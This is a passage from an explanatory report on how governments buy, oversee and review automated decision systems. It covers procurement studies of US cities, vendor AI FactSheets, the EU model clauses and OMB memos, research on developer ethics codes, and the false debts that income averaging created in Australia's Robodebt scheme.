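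The timing of an assessment matters as much as its independence. Canadian departments should complete the assessment at the start of the design phase, when the plan is still easy to change, and again before launch to check that the result matches the system they built. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's discussion paper, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, lists peer review, periodic review and the timing of publication among the challenges. Departments also need a new assessment after a significant change to a system, according to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

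Departments have to publish only the second assessment, so the public can't tell whether the first one changed anything. If the housing office planned to let software stop payments automatically, then added a caseworker because the first assessment came out at Level III, the published assessment would look the same as if the caseworker had been in the plan from the start. Publishing both assessments, with a note of what the office altered, delayed or dropped in between, would take almost no extra work, since the office has to write both anyway.

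## Writing the principles into government purchases

An assessment may conclude that a caseworker has to approve every stopped payment. But if the housing office buys its software, a vendor has to build that step, and the vendor is obliged to deliver only what the contract requires. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). All seven cities used AI from vendors, and five could not develop their own.

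### How a principle gets lost during a purchase

Suppose the office wants fraud-detection software that is no more likely to flag honest single parents than other honest claimants. The purchase begins with a statement of need. A request for "software to detect more fraud" omits the effect on honest claimants. The office could instead write that it wants fewer wrong payments without more needless investigations. This wording also allows solutions other than software, such as a clearer form.

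The next step is the tender, often a request for proposals, in which the buyer lists its requirements and vendors reply with detailed offers. Requiring vendors to report false positive rates by family status, measured on the office's own past cases, demands more than a promise that the product is fair, because they have to measure the rates and may have to reveal a bad result.

Staff then evaluate the bids. A procurement specialist showed Johnson and colleagues how her city did this. Ten employees each gave every vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. As with Canada's impact scores, high scores on some criteria can make up for a serious weakness on another. With five criteria, a vendor that scores 15 on four of them and 1 on fairness gets 61 points, which beats a vendor that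 scores 12 on all five and gets 60. The office can prevent this by making fairness a requirement for every bid.

A salesperson's promise at a demonstration may have no force unless someone writes it into the contract. Cities and vendors often start from standard agreements that their own lawyers wrote. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract allowed only five support calls. Cities also had to sign before they could try systems behind a vendor's paywall. After harms appeared in use, three employees regretted how they had negotiated a contract.

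When a contract comes up for renewal, the buyer can add requirements it forgot the first time, but cities hesitate to drop a system their staff depend on. Vendors also add AI to software that a city already has under contract, so the city gets the new feature without a tender or an evaluation. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Employees elsewhere struggled to turn off AI features in office software they needed.

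### Purchases that skip the process

These stages apply to a full competitive purchase, but Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities usually acquire AI in other ways. Below a certain price, which varies by city, employees can buy what they like with a government purchasing card. A procurement director explained that these thresholds use price to sort purchases by risk. Price is a reasonable measure of risk for office chairs, but not for AI. In one city, for example, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed confidential information about residents to its vendor. Vendors also give AI to cities, and Palantir donated predictive policing software to New Orleans.

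Cities can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already signed. This saves months of work, but the city often accepts the terms unchanged, so anything the first government left out is missing from the city's contract too.

Older rules also determine who can examine a purchase. In one of the seven cities, the police and the public schools could buy technology without consulting the IT department. In another, every employee had to request an IT review before buying software. Three of the cities had added a separate AI review, which can catch free tools that never go through procurement.

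A review protects residents only if the reviewer can refuse the purchase. In one city where the council had made AI reviews compulsory, the IT director rejected a product when the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. Reviewers in other cities lacked that authority, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

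Even a compulsory review may cover the wrong things. Ordinary IT reviews cover security, ease of use and compatibility, and reviewers tend to assume that software does what its makers programmed it to do. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor. Cities with established privacy programmes were more likely to ask where training data came from and whether people had consented.

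The interviews can't establish what share of AI purchases escape review. The researchers found the cities through personal contacts, most of the employees worked in large or medium-sized cities, and no vendors or residents took part. The account of the rules is more reliable because the researchers checked the spending thresholds against each city's procurement handbook.

### What vendors disclose when a city asks

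American state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition in 2023 to share tools for governing AI, and it now has more than 600 member organisations. Its best-known tool is the AI FactSheet, a list of 23 open-ended questions for vendors on topics such as training data, performance and bias. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies.

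Two researchers independently scored the sheets on a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. They settled disagreements by discussion. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, and a 3 meant substantive disclosure.

| Subject | What the 39 sheets contained |
|---|---|
| Intended use and its limits | 16 got the top score |
| Training data | 22 got the lowest score and 10 the middle one |
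| Performance | 21 gave no results, although 18 of those mentioned some measure of performance |

One vendor wrote that its model had been trained on "tens of thousands of images" but did not say what they showed. Another claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". A housing office could learn little from that figure, because if 3% of claims are fraudulent, software that never flags anyone is 97% accurate. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, so a city could not fairly compare their products.

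Kuehnert and colleagues attribute these gaps mainly to the vendors' incentives. The coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry, where customers may first encounter a product. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet. The open-ended questions also let vendors choose flattering answers. Asked about performance, one vendor reported a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time staff spend writing reports, which is useful to a buyer but does not measure whether the reports are accurate.

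Competitors can read the registry too, and they can use public records laws to obtain what a vendor tells a city privately. Vendors therefore keep their methods secret. Some could not answer questions about training data because they had built their product on another company's model and had never seen the data. Some buyers did not want the details either. One city finance specialist cared only whether a product solved the problem.

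The incentives probably also put vendors at a disadvantage for disclosing poor results. A vendor that reports a high error rate for older applicants appears in the registry beside 21 that report no results, and a hurried buyer may well choose one of those 21.

Kuehnert and colleagues still think the sheets are useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through "mandatory human review", a city can ask who does the reviewing and what happens when the reviewer disagrees with the software. A privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the city not to use them against it. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on the sheets alone, and recommend audits, pilots and tests as well.

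This is sensible advice, but the evidence for the benefits of dialogue is weaker than the evidence for the gaps. The researchers did not compare cities that followed up to those that didn't. The interviewees were unusually interested in AI governance, and the researchers volunteered in the coalition. Johnson and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the FactSheet study, report that vendors refused direct requests for accuracy figures by demographic group, which is a reason to doubt the benefits of dialogue.

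The city also can't enforce what a vendor says in a conversation. It could attach the completed sheet to the contract and make the vendor guarantee that the answers are true. Vendors would probably write less, but a false answer would be a breach of contract.

### A standard, model clauses and a taxonomy

Three recent documents offer buyers more than a questionnaire. The first is IEEE 3119, a 177-page standard published in May 2025 (IEEE, 2025). It covers defining the problem, preparing the tender, evaluating vendors and their products, and negotiating and monitoring the contract, with methods for managing risk throughout. IEEE argues in *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement* that traditional government purchasing no longer suits technology with such large social effects. Waters and Miller make a similar case for high-risk systems, based on the duty of care that governments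 owe the public.

The second is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a ready-made text that public bodies can attach to their own contracts. It requires the supplier to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, check its data for bias, keep logs, and correct the system if it stops complying. The clauses are voluntary and, according to their disclaimer, are a working document that does not reflect the Commission's official position. Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* dates the current version to 5 March 2025. A light version covers AI that is not high-risk. Writing about an earlier draft in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells predicted that most purchases would fall under the light version and feared that buyers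 and vendors would play down a system's risks to qualify for it.

*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) offers a taxonomy of what a buyer should specify about how people work with a system. Its five headings are transparency, human oversight, users' competence and mental workload, accountability, and predictable behaviour when the system changes. Under each heading, the buyer turns a principle into a requirement and then into a clause. The clause can be a minimum every bid must meet, a criterion for comparing bids, or a condition the buyer tests before accepting the system.

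| Document | What the buyer gets | What the buyer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 3119 | A process from the first statement of the problem to monitoring the contract | Pay $172 for it and find staff to follow it |
| EU model clauses | Contract language, including audit rights | Fill in blank annexes on accuracy and oversight |
| Abbasi and colleagues | A way to turn a principle into a clause | Write the clauses, since the taxonomy is untested and has few examples |

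A buyer could use all three, because they serve different purposes. The EU clauses would probably help a small council most, since lawyers can adapt a text much faster than they can introduce a new process. None of the three helps with a purchase that an employee makes by card without telling anyone.

### A clause for meaningful human oversight

Under the EU clauses, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends. But the annex for the specific measures is optional and blank. Abbasi and colleagues warn that an override can exist on paper and still be unusable, for instance because staff have too little time. The housing office could fill the gap with terms like these, in which all the figures are illustrative:

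1. **Control:** The system may recommend stopping a payment, but only a caseworker can stop it. Rejecting a recommendation takes no more steps than accepting it. The office can switch off the recommendations without the supplier's help.
2. **Information:** Before the caseworker decides, the screen shows the main reasons for the recommendation and the data behind it.
3. **Records:** The system logs each recommendation, the software version, the caseworker's decision and the time the caseworker spent on it. The office can read the log at any time.
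4. **Acceptance test:** The office takes 200 past cases to which it knows the right answer and puts a wrong recommendation into 40 of them at random. Caseworkers handle all 200 at their normal pace. The system passes if they reject at least 36 of the 40 wrong recommendations and no more than 16 of the 160 right ones, and if every decision takes effect and appears in the log. The supplier has 30 days to correct a failure. After a second failure, the office may reject the system and recover what it has paid.
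5. **Changes:** The supplier needs the office's written approval to alter the model or add an AI feature, and the office may repeat the test first.
6. **Audit:** Once a year, and after any major change, the office or an independent auditor may repeat the test, inspect the documentation and interview the supplier's staff. The office may publish the findings.
7. **Breach:** If the supplier breaks any of these terms, the office may switch off the recommendations and withhold the monthly fee until the supplier corrects the fault. After 30 days it may end the contract and keep the logs. The supplier pays the cost of re-examining every payment that staff stopped during the breach.

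The test limits wrongly rejected recommendations because caseworkers who rejected everything would catch all 40 errors. Planting 40 errors rather than ten also makes a weak system less likely to pass. If caseworkers using the system catch 95% of errors on average, they will reach the pass mark of 36 about 95% of the time. If they catch only 80%, they will reach it about 8% of the time. With ten planted errors and a pass mark of nine, the weaker system would pass about 38% of the time.

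A supplier could object that the result depends on the caseworkers' training and workload, which it doesn't control. To address this, the office could first give its caseworkers similar cases without the software and base the pass mark on their results.

These terms are stricter than the EU clauses in several places. Here the office decides whether the system has been delivered after running its own test, whereas under the EU text delivery happens when the supplier tells the buyer that the system meets the agreed conditions. The EU text also makes real-time access to logs optional. Its audit article puts the supplier in default if it misses a deadline to fix defects, but read literally, the deadline applies only to breaches of that article. An office that copies the EU text should extend the deadline to every obligation in the contract.

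The office buying the software also has duties, such as giving caseworkers enough time to review each case. If it gives each caseworker 100 cases a day, the log may show them approving cases after four seconds, and the supplier will rightly say that the software is not to blame. Claimants usually can't enforce a contract between an office and its supplier, so they still need a right of appeal against the office.

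How much such terms improve results for the public is also uncertain. Johnson and colleagues collected employees' accounts, Kuehnert and colleagues measured disclosure, and Abbasi and colleagues left testing for later, so none of them linked a contract term to outcomes for residents. Some cities have adopted language from the coalition's model vendor agreement, which requires vendors to fix AI incidents and let governments audit performance. Researchers could begin to test the effect by comparing how often those cities and others have to reverse wrongful decisions, though cities that adopt strong terms are probably better run in other ways too.

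### The values a contract carries

Recent American policy shows that the same contract terms can serve quite different values. In April 2025, OMB replaced the memorandum *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (OMB, 2025). The new memorandum, issued alongside M-25-21 on the use of AI, stresses a competitive American market and warns agencies against costly dependence on a single vendor. According to the White House (2025), the federal chief information officer blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing processes. The content changed less than the new title suggests. Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* notes that M-25-22 still deals with performance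 monitoring and with risks to privacy and civil rights.

OMB followed in December 2025 with M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo carries out the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" and applies to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Its first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Its second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to deliberately encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

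| | M-26-04 | EU clauses for high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Every large language model an agency buys, except for national security systems | High-risk AI, such as software for deciding who is eligible for welfare |
| What the vendor must avoid | Untruthful or ideologically slanted answers | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, including unlawful discrimination |
| Minimum evidence | A use policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a way to report bad answers | Tests before delivery, technical documentation and cooperation with audits |
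| Legal force | Binding on agencies | Voluntary |

OMB's reason is that federal staff and the public need reliable answers, free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". This concern is legitimate, since a chatbot that gave housing applicants politically slanted answers would serve them badly whichever way it leaned, and requiring it to admit uncertainty would help any applicant. The Europeans focus more on how a system affects people's rights. They can rely on discrimination law, which gives buyers a more settled test than "ideological" does. But a system could satisfy that law and still give residents false information, so the American principles cover something European buyers should want too.

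The two sets of values can also conflict. Suppose a developer adjusts a model so that it stops describing single mothers as likely to commit fraud. A European buyer might see this as correcting bias, while an American agency might ask whether the developer had encoded an ideological judgement. M-26-04 allows agencies to ask vendors about changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government, which would include the EU and American states. The memorandum does not forbid such a change, but the vendor would have to disclose it.

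Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism holds regardless of one's view of the two principles, because vendors revealed so little in their FactSheets. Under M-26-04, agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. Renewal is a good time to add the terms, but a contract with years left to run may stay unchanged until then.

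Both memoranda appear to remain in effect. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, added M-25-22 to its policy database in May 2026 (OECD, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, 2026). M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The General Services Administration has written an AI clause for federal contracts. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of a draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". Around 1 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking, the agency issued a version that incorporated some of the comments. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that agencies could use it immediately, but Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*,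 gives 19 October as its effective date.

European buyers could borrow a contract term from M-26-04 without adopting the memo's values. OMB tells agencies to state in the contract that the memo's requirements are material to the vendor's eligibility and payment, so that an agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. The housing office could include a similar term for human oversight, which would make it harder for a supplier to argue that a missing override button is too minor a fault to justify ending the contract.

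## Codes, checklists and authority inside development teams

A contract can require an override button, but a developer still has to build it and decide what to do if it sometimes fails. Suppose a developer at the housing office's supplier is checking test cases three days before launch and finds that the software treats a missing payslip as a false declaration of income. It would recommend stopping payments to people whose employers are slow with paperwork. Whether anyone loses rent money now depends on what she does and what her manager allows.

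Organisations try to influence such moments with codes of ethics, training, checklists, software toolkits, specialist ethics staff and rewards.

### Noticing a problem, seeing it as ethical and acting on it

The developer could fail at three points. She might miss the payslip error because she is looking for crashes. She might notice it but treat it as a data-cleaning job for the next version. Or she might realise that people could lose their homes and still keep quiet, because a late launch would cost her team its bonus.

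The World Economic Forum's *Ethics by Design: An organizational approach to responsible use of technology* (2020) adopts a scheme of three processes from the behavioural scientists Nicholas Epley and David Tannenbaum: attention, construal and motivation. Reminders and checklists mainly direct attention. Training in moral reasoning and conversations with affected people change construal, or how someone interprets a situation. Workplace norms and rewards affect motivation. A code of ethics gives people words for a problem, but it won't help much if nobody thinks of it at the right moment or if managers punish those who follow it.

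The white paper argues that leaders expect too much of training and give too little attention to the conditions in which people work. In one of its examples, a pop-up message in New Mexico reminded unemployment claimants to report the previous week's earnings accurately, and overpayments fell by 35%. The result is encouraging, but a claimant filling in one box has an easier task than a developer looking for a problem that nobody has listed. Deloitte, a consultancy that helped produce the paper, also sells advice on technology ethics.

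*The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they have some authority to intervene but often do not realise how many ethical decisions they make. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) recommends that engineers concentrate on the choices they control. If a client wants to keep birds off a property, for instance, the engineer may have no say over the aim but can still choose a net over poison.

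### What the ACM code experiment found

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. The ACM intends the code as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code serves that purpose in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*

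The researchers recruited 63 undergraduates from a software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, were told that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and they saw a short version with the option to open the full text. The others were told only that strong ethical standards were the backbone. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and, for each one, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Seven scenarios came from questions on an online forum for programmers, on topics such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. The other four came from an earlier study of corporate codes.

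Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for students or professionals. The result for students stayed the same when the researchers excluded two who had barely looked at the material.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. On the vignette about user data, 59% of the professionals who saw the code chose the second action, compared with 46% of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. But even if the code had raised the share making a certain choice from 50% to 65%, the researchers would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting this on a single vignette with groups of 49 and 56 professionals. They tested each vignette separately, so they could have missed a small shift in the same direction across all 11. On some vignettes the code had little room to help. For example, 59 of the 63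 students chose to stay late at the office rather than take source code home on a personal hard drive.

The experiment's design limits its conclusion in other ways. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal rather than with no appeal at all. McNamara and colleagues measured what people said they would do after a brief look at a document, with no boss or deadline involved. They did not test whether years of working under a code change someone's habits, or whether an employee can use one to win an argument. Their result is good evidence that circulating a code will not noticeably improve decisions by itself.

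*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that several other studies also found guidelines alone ineffective. Experiments in other fields have had more mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite several in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and others that found no effect.

News stories may work better. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars look cleaner during emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software, while the other students were significantly more willing. However, the study did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways.

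### Reminders, better data and training

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, measured what engineers built rather than what they said. About 400 engineers, most on a machine learning course and 60 of them freelancers, each wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from biographical details. The researchers compared each program's predictions for 20,000 new people with their real test results. In some records, they also changed only the person's gender to see whether the prediction changed.

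Most of the engineers received training data from an unrepresentative sample, a problem Amsterdam also had with its records of past investigations. The researchers assigned engineers at random to four conditions:

| What the engineers received | Result |
|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | The baseline for comparison |
| Representative data | Less bias, and more hours of work on the program |
| Unrepresentative data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, but mainly for reasons other than less bias |
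| Unrepresentative data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the data | Less bias from engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it, and the programs were worse than with the reminder alone |

The reminder mostly reduced the variance of the software's errors rather than their bias. Software that underestimates the incomes of all single parents by €100 is biased. If its estimate is €100 too high for one single parent and €100 too low for the next, its errors have high variance but cancel out on average. A checklist that asks "Have you considered bias?" may therefore make a team more careful without making its software fairer.

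Better data helped most. About a third of the benefit came from the engineers, who worked harder and responded more to incentives when they had better data. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased programs. But men's errors tended to resemble other men's, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman improved accuracy. This supports mixed teams, but not leaving fairness to the minority members of an organisation. The engineers were working on a course assignment, so the findings may not carry over to government projects or other tasks, but few studies of ethics interventions measure the result so directly.

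Recent research on training has mostly measured awareness. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested a role-playing exercise with 45 science and engineering undergraduates. In a session of about 75 minutes, groups listed the people a technology would affect, wrote reviews of it from those people's points of view, and discussed problems and solutions. AI agents with different ethical outlooks took part, and another moderated. The students' ethical sensitivity improved, which suggests that such exercises can help people notice and interpret ethical problems but does not establish that they would later delay a launch because of one.

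Knowing about ethical problems often doesn't change what people do. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a survey of computer science students in Canada and the United States, found that they knew a lot about the ethical problems they might face at work. Yet most of those with concerns still planned to apply to companies whose actions they disagreed with. They also regularly underestimated how many of their peers shared their concerns. An employer could correct that mistake among its staff with an anonymous survey. The developer with the payslip problem might speak up sooner if she knew that half her team was worried too.

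### Whether anyone knows if toolkits work

Tools for responsible AI include checklists, workshop guides, templates for describing a dataset, and fairness toolkits, which are software that compares a model's errors across groups. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that evaluated 27 such tools. Most of the publications tested whether people found a tool usable, usually in small studies outside real workplaces, and few tested whether it changed how teams built AI.

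A tool can be easy to use and still fail to achieve its purpose. If a template for describing datasets is meant to reduce the misuse of data, researchers have to test whether adopting it does so. Berman and colleagues suggest learning from education, where the US government runs a clearinghouse that reviews the evidence on new teaching methods. Schools vary as much as software firms do, so differences between firms are not a good reason to skip testing. Fairness is harder to measure than reading ability, since people disagree about what counts as fair.

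Toolkits also leave their users with the hardest decision, which is what counts as fair enough. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), an ethics worker recalls recommending fairness toolkits to engineers, who asked whether the target was 80% or 85%. Often there was no clear answer. Amsterdam had worked out its own answer before it tested Smart Check, and its bias measurements led the developers to reweight the model. Such a tool can change a design when a team has already chosen a measure and somebody has the authority to act on the result.

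### What happens when engineers object

Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley in mid-2024. Most of the developers (78%) agreed that technology can unintentionally undermine democratic ideals such as civil liberties. When asked what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for instance by building a feature that could help to spy on citizens, 74% said they would still build it. The other 26% said they would refuse or take the matter to someone senior. The sample was not random and the question was hypothetical, but the survey suggests that many developers see the danger and lack the motivation to act on it.

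Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked engineers about concerns they had actually had. They received 115 survey responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. People with a story to tell were more likely to take part, so the study can't establish how common any outcome is. It does show how much depends on what an engineer is objecting to:

| Object of the concern | Example | What happened |
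|---|---|---|
| A bug | Wrong data in a simulation of lifting cranes | The company investigated and found the error |
| A feature | Rounding map coordinates in a way that could deny people insurance | The client rejected a fix, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and he quit |
| A product | Telecoms software that an engineer suspected of aiding state surveillance | He felt powerless because the product was already in use |
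| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in raising it |

The insurance engineer had proposed that the system answer "check further" instead of yes or no for a property near the boundary of a flood zone. The developer in the housing office could suggest the same for missing payslips. The office would presumably want to fix this fault, so she is more likely to succeed than someone who thinks the office should not score claimants at all.

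Money and immigration status affected who could risk objecting. Some engineers had savings or parents who would help them, while others had families to support or visas that would force them to leave the country unless they found another job quickly. Several described anxiety or depression after raising a concern. Resigning sometimes ended a project, but one engineer who turned down a contract learned that the company had hired someone else. The most successful objectors had leverage. One man told a manager that the company would have to write him up or fire him before he would rush out a hospital software update, and management reconsidered whether the update was needed.

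Specialist ethics staff may not be able to spare ordinary engineers this risk. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and found that many lacked the authority to require changes. Product managers controlled budgets and timetables, and often consulted ethics staff only when a model was nearly ready to launch. Promotions depended on measures such as revenue and user numbers, which a fairness check could not easily improve. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships ethics workers relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

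Ethics staff therefore had to persuade people. One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. This works when fixing an ethical problem also improves the product, as with the payslip error, but not when the honest argument is that the organisation should earn less or launch later. Interviewees had better experiences when teams consulted them early in a design, and some wanted leaders to make early consultation compulsory.

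### Teams in the public sector

Public bodies do not have to please investors, and some of Widder and colleagues' interviewees thought concerns were easier to resolve in government or at non-profits. But in *Paper vs. practice*, Fest, Wieringa and Wagner (2022) concluded that ethical and legal frameworks had little direct effect on the daily practice of people who work with data in 25 Dutch municipalities and the national police. They used interviews, meetings and observation over several years. One person asked "yes but how?" about the principle that officials should be able to explain an algorithm.

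Fest and colleagues also found that staff were dealing with many of the issues in the frameworks anyway. For example, an official may limit who can see a file because a colleague once made a mistake, without having read the relevant principle. This makes a framework's effect harder to judge, since good practice can exist without it. According to a summary in *Responsible and accountable data science*, they recommend addressing key issues throughout a project and also training colleagues outside data science. Those colleagues include the managers who decide whether to delay a launch.

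In Britain, staff have ignored even a specific rule. Central government guidance in 2024 told civil servants never to put sensitive or personal data into generative AI tools. In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people in and around British government in mid-2025, with a focus on services for children with special educational needs. Interviewees said that council staff were secretly pasting internal case notes into ChatGPT. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common this is. Still, busy caseworkers have an obvious motive, and councils would probably achieve more by offering an approved tool than by circulating the rule again.

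### The comparison with medicine

The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that principles have worked in medicine because the profession supports them in ways that AI development does not. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and owe the patient a duty of care. A long professional tradition describes what a good doctor does. Medicine has proven methods for applying principles in clinical practice, and doctors who breach its standards can face professional discipline or legal action. AI developers usually serve an employer, come from many backgrounds, have few tested methods for applying principles and rarely answer personally for harm.

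Most of the evidence on developers fits this argument. The evaluations that Berman and colleagues reviewed show the lack of proven methods. Accountability is weak too. Miklian and Hoelscher note that the ACM code is poorly enforced, whereas a doctor who breaks medicine's rules can lose the right to practise.

The argument about shared aims is less convincing for public systems. A housing office exists to help people in need of housing, and its staff have legal duties to them. This aim conflicts with its duty to protect public money, but hospitals face a similar conflict when they ration treatment. The supplier's developers are closer to Mittelstadt's description, since they owe their duties to a company that may have no contact with claimants. The differences he lists could also change. A government could require the lead developers of high-risk public systems to hold a licence, which would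 add personal accountability and give them a good reason to refuse instructions that could lead to its loss.

However, giving developers more power would not guarantee better decisions. Selling and Strimling (2026), in *Shaping AI from within*, report that AI developers' values differ significantly from those of the wider public. An engineer who blocks a feature for reasons of conscience may be overruling elected officials as well as a careless manager. Refusing to work on a feature is easier to defend than vetoing it. Developers who want to do more than refuse need a way to raise their concerns with someone accountable to the public.

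### Ethics washing and the replies to it

Critics go further than Mittelstadt and argue that many ethics programmes are not meant to work. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) defines ethics washing as using ethical language to deflect criticism without changing anything of substance. Critics say companies publish voluntary principles to improve their reputations and persuade governments that regulation is unnecessary. Ethics staff who lack the power to stop a product are then there only for show. Public bodies can do the same, for example by announcing a fairness framework while still using a vendor's untested software.

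Ali and colleagues think the charge that company ethics programmes are a pretence is partly true but too simple. The ethics workers they interviewed changed some products, though their success depended on personal relationships and on who happened to be in charge. Leaders can sincerely want an ethics team and still fail to give it authority. If a programme is a pretence, outsiders should ignore it and press for regulation, but if it is sincere and weak, giving its staff more authority could make it useful.

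Another defence of codes is that employees can cite a published commitment. The evidence for this is anecdotal and mixed. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees worried that a job-matching service in the aid sector did not vet employers properly. He quoted his organisation's code of ethics to senior managers and urged them to invest more in the problem or slow down. A director told him that his career in the sector was pretty much over. Another participant's company had a policy that employees could refuse to work on software for military use. This policy was much more useful than a general code because it gave employees a specific right, which they could use without first winning a moral argument.

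Some writers warn against the opposite mistake, dismissing moral reasoning because companies have misused its vocabulary. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti calls this "ethics bashing". Even under a complete statute, officials would still need moral reasoning to decide how many needless investigations are too many. *The AI Ethicist's Dirty Hands Problem* (2022) observes that ethicists who stay outside the industry avoid complicity with it but risk having no influence.

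As with impact assessments, outsiders can judge an ethics programme by what it has changed. If a city's ethics team has not delayed or altered any launches in several years, it may be catching problems well before launch, in which case the city should be able to produce the early designs that changed.

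## Reviewing decisions and stopping a faulty system

Even a city with a good ethics team will sometimes launch a faulty system. Claimants then need the office to notify them of each decision and explain it, and they need a reviewer or tribunal with the power to change it. People who never complain depend on officials to monitor the results and suspend the system when it goes wrong. All these safeguards failed in Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme, which began with pilots in 2015 and used unlawful calculations until November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations in its *Report* (2023).

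### How averaging created false debts

Australian law bases welfare payments on what a person earns each fortnight. But employers gave the tax office one total for a longer period, often the whole year. The Department of Human Services compared these totals with the income people had declared. If someone didn't explain a difference, software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

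Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and lawfully claims benefits for the next 13. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and the software assumes she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
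| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What the software assumed she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit the software calculated | None | A$175 |

The software finds an overpayment of A$425 in each of the last 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in total. With the scheme's 10% penalty, she owes A$6,077.50, although she declared everything correctly and received exactly what the law allowed.

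Averaging gives the right answer if a person earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work. It suits students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as an expert who reported to the Commission points out on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy site. The department already had evidence of the problem in 2014, when its own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. Some of the differences may have been small, but this result should have stopped the project before the first letter went out.

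### Who had to prove the debt

For years before Robodebt, the department compared tax and welfare records and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Staff examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients, and could legally require employers to supply detailed pay records.

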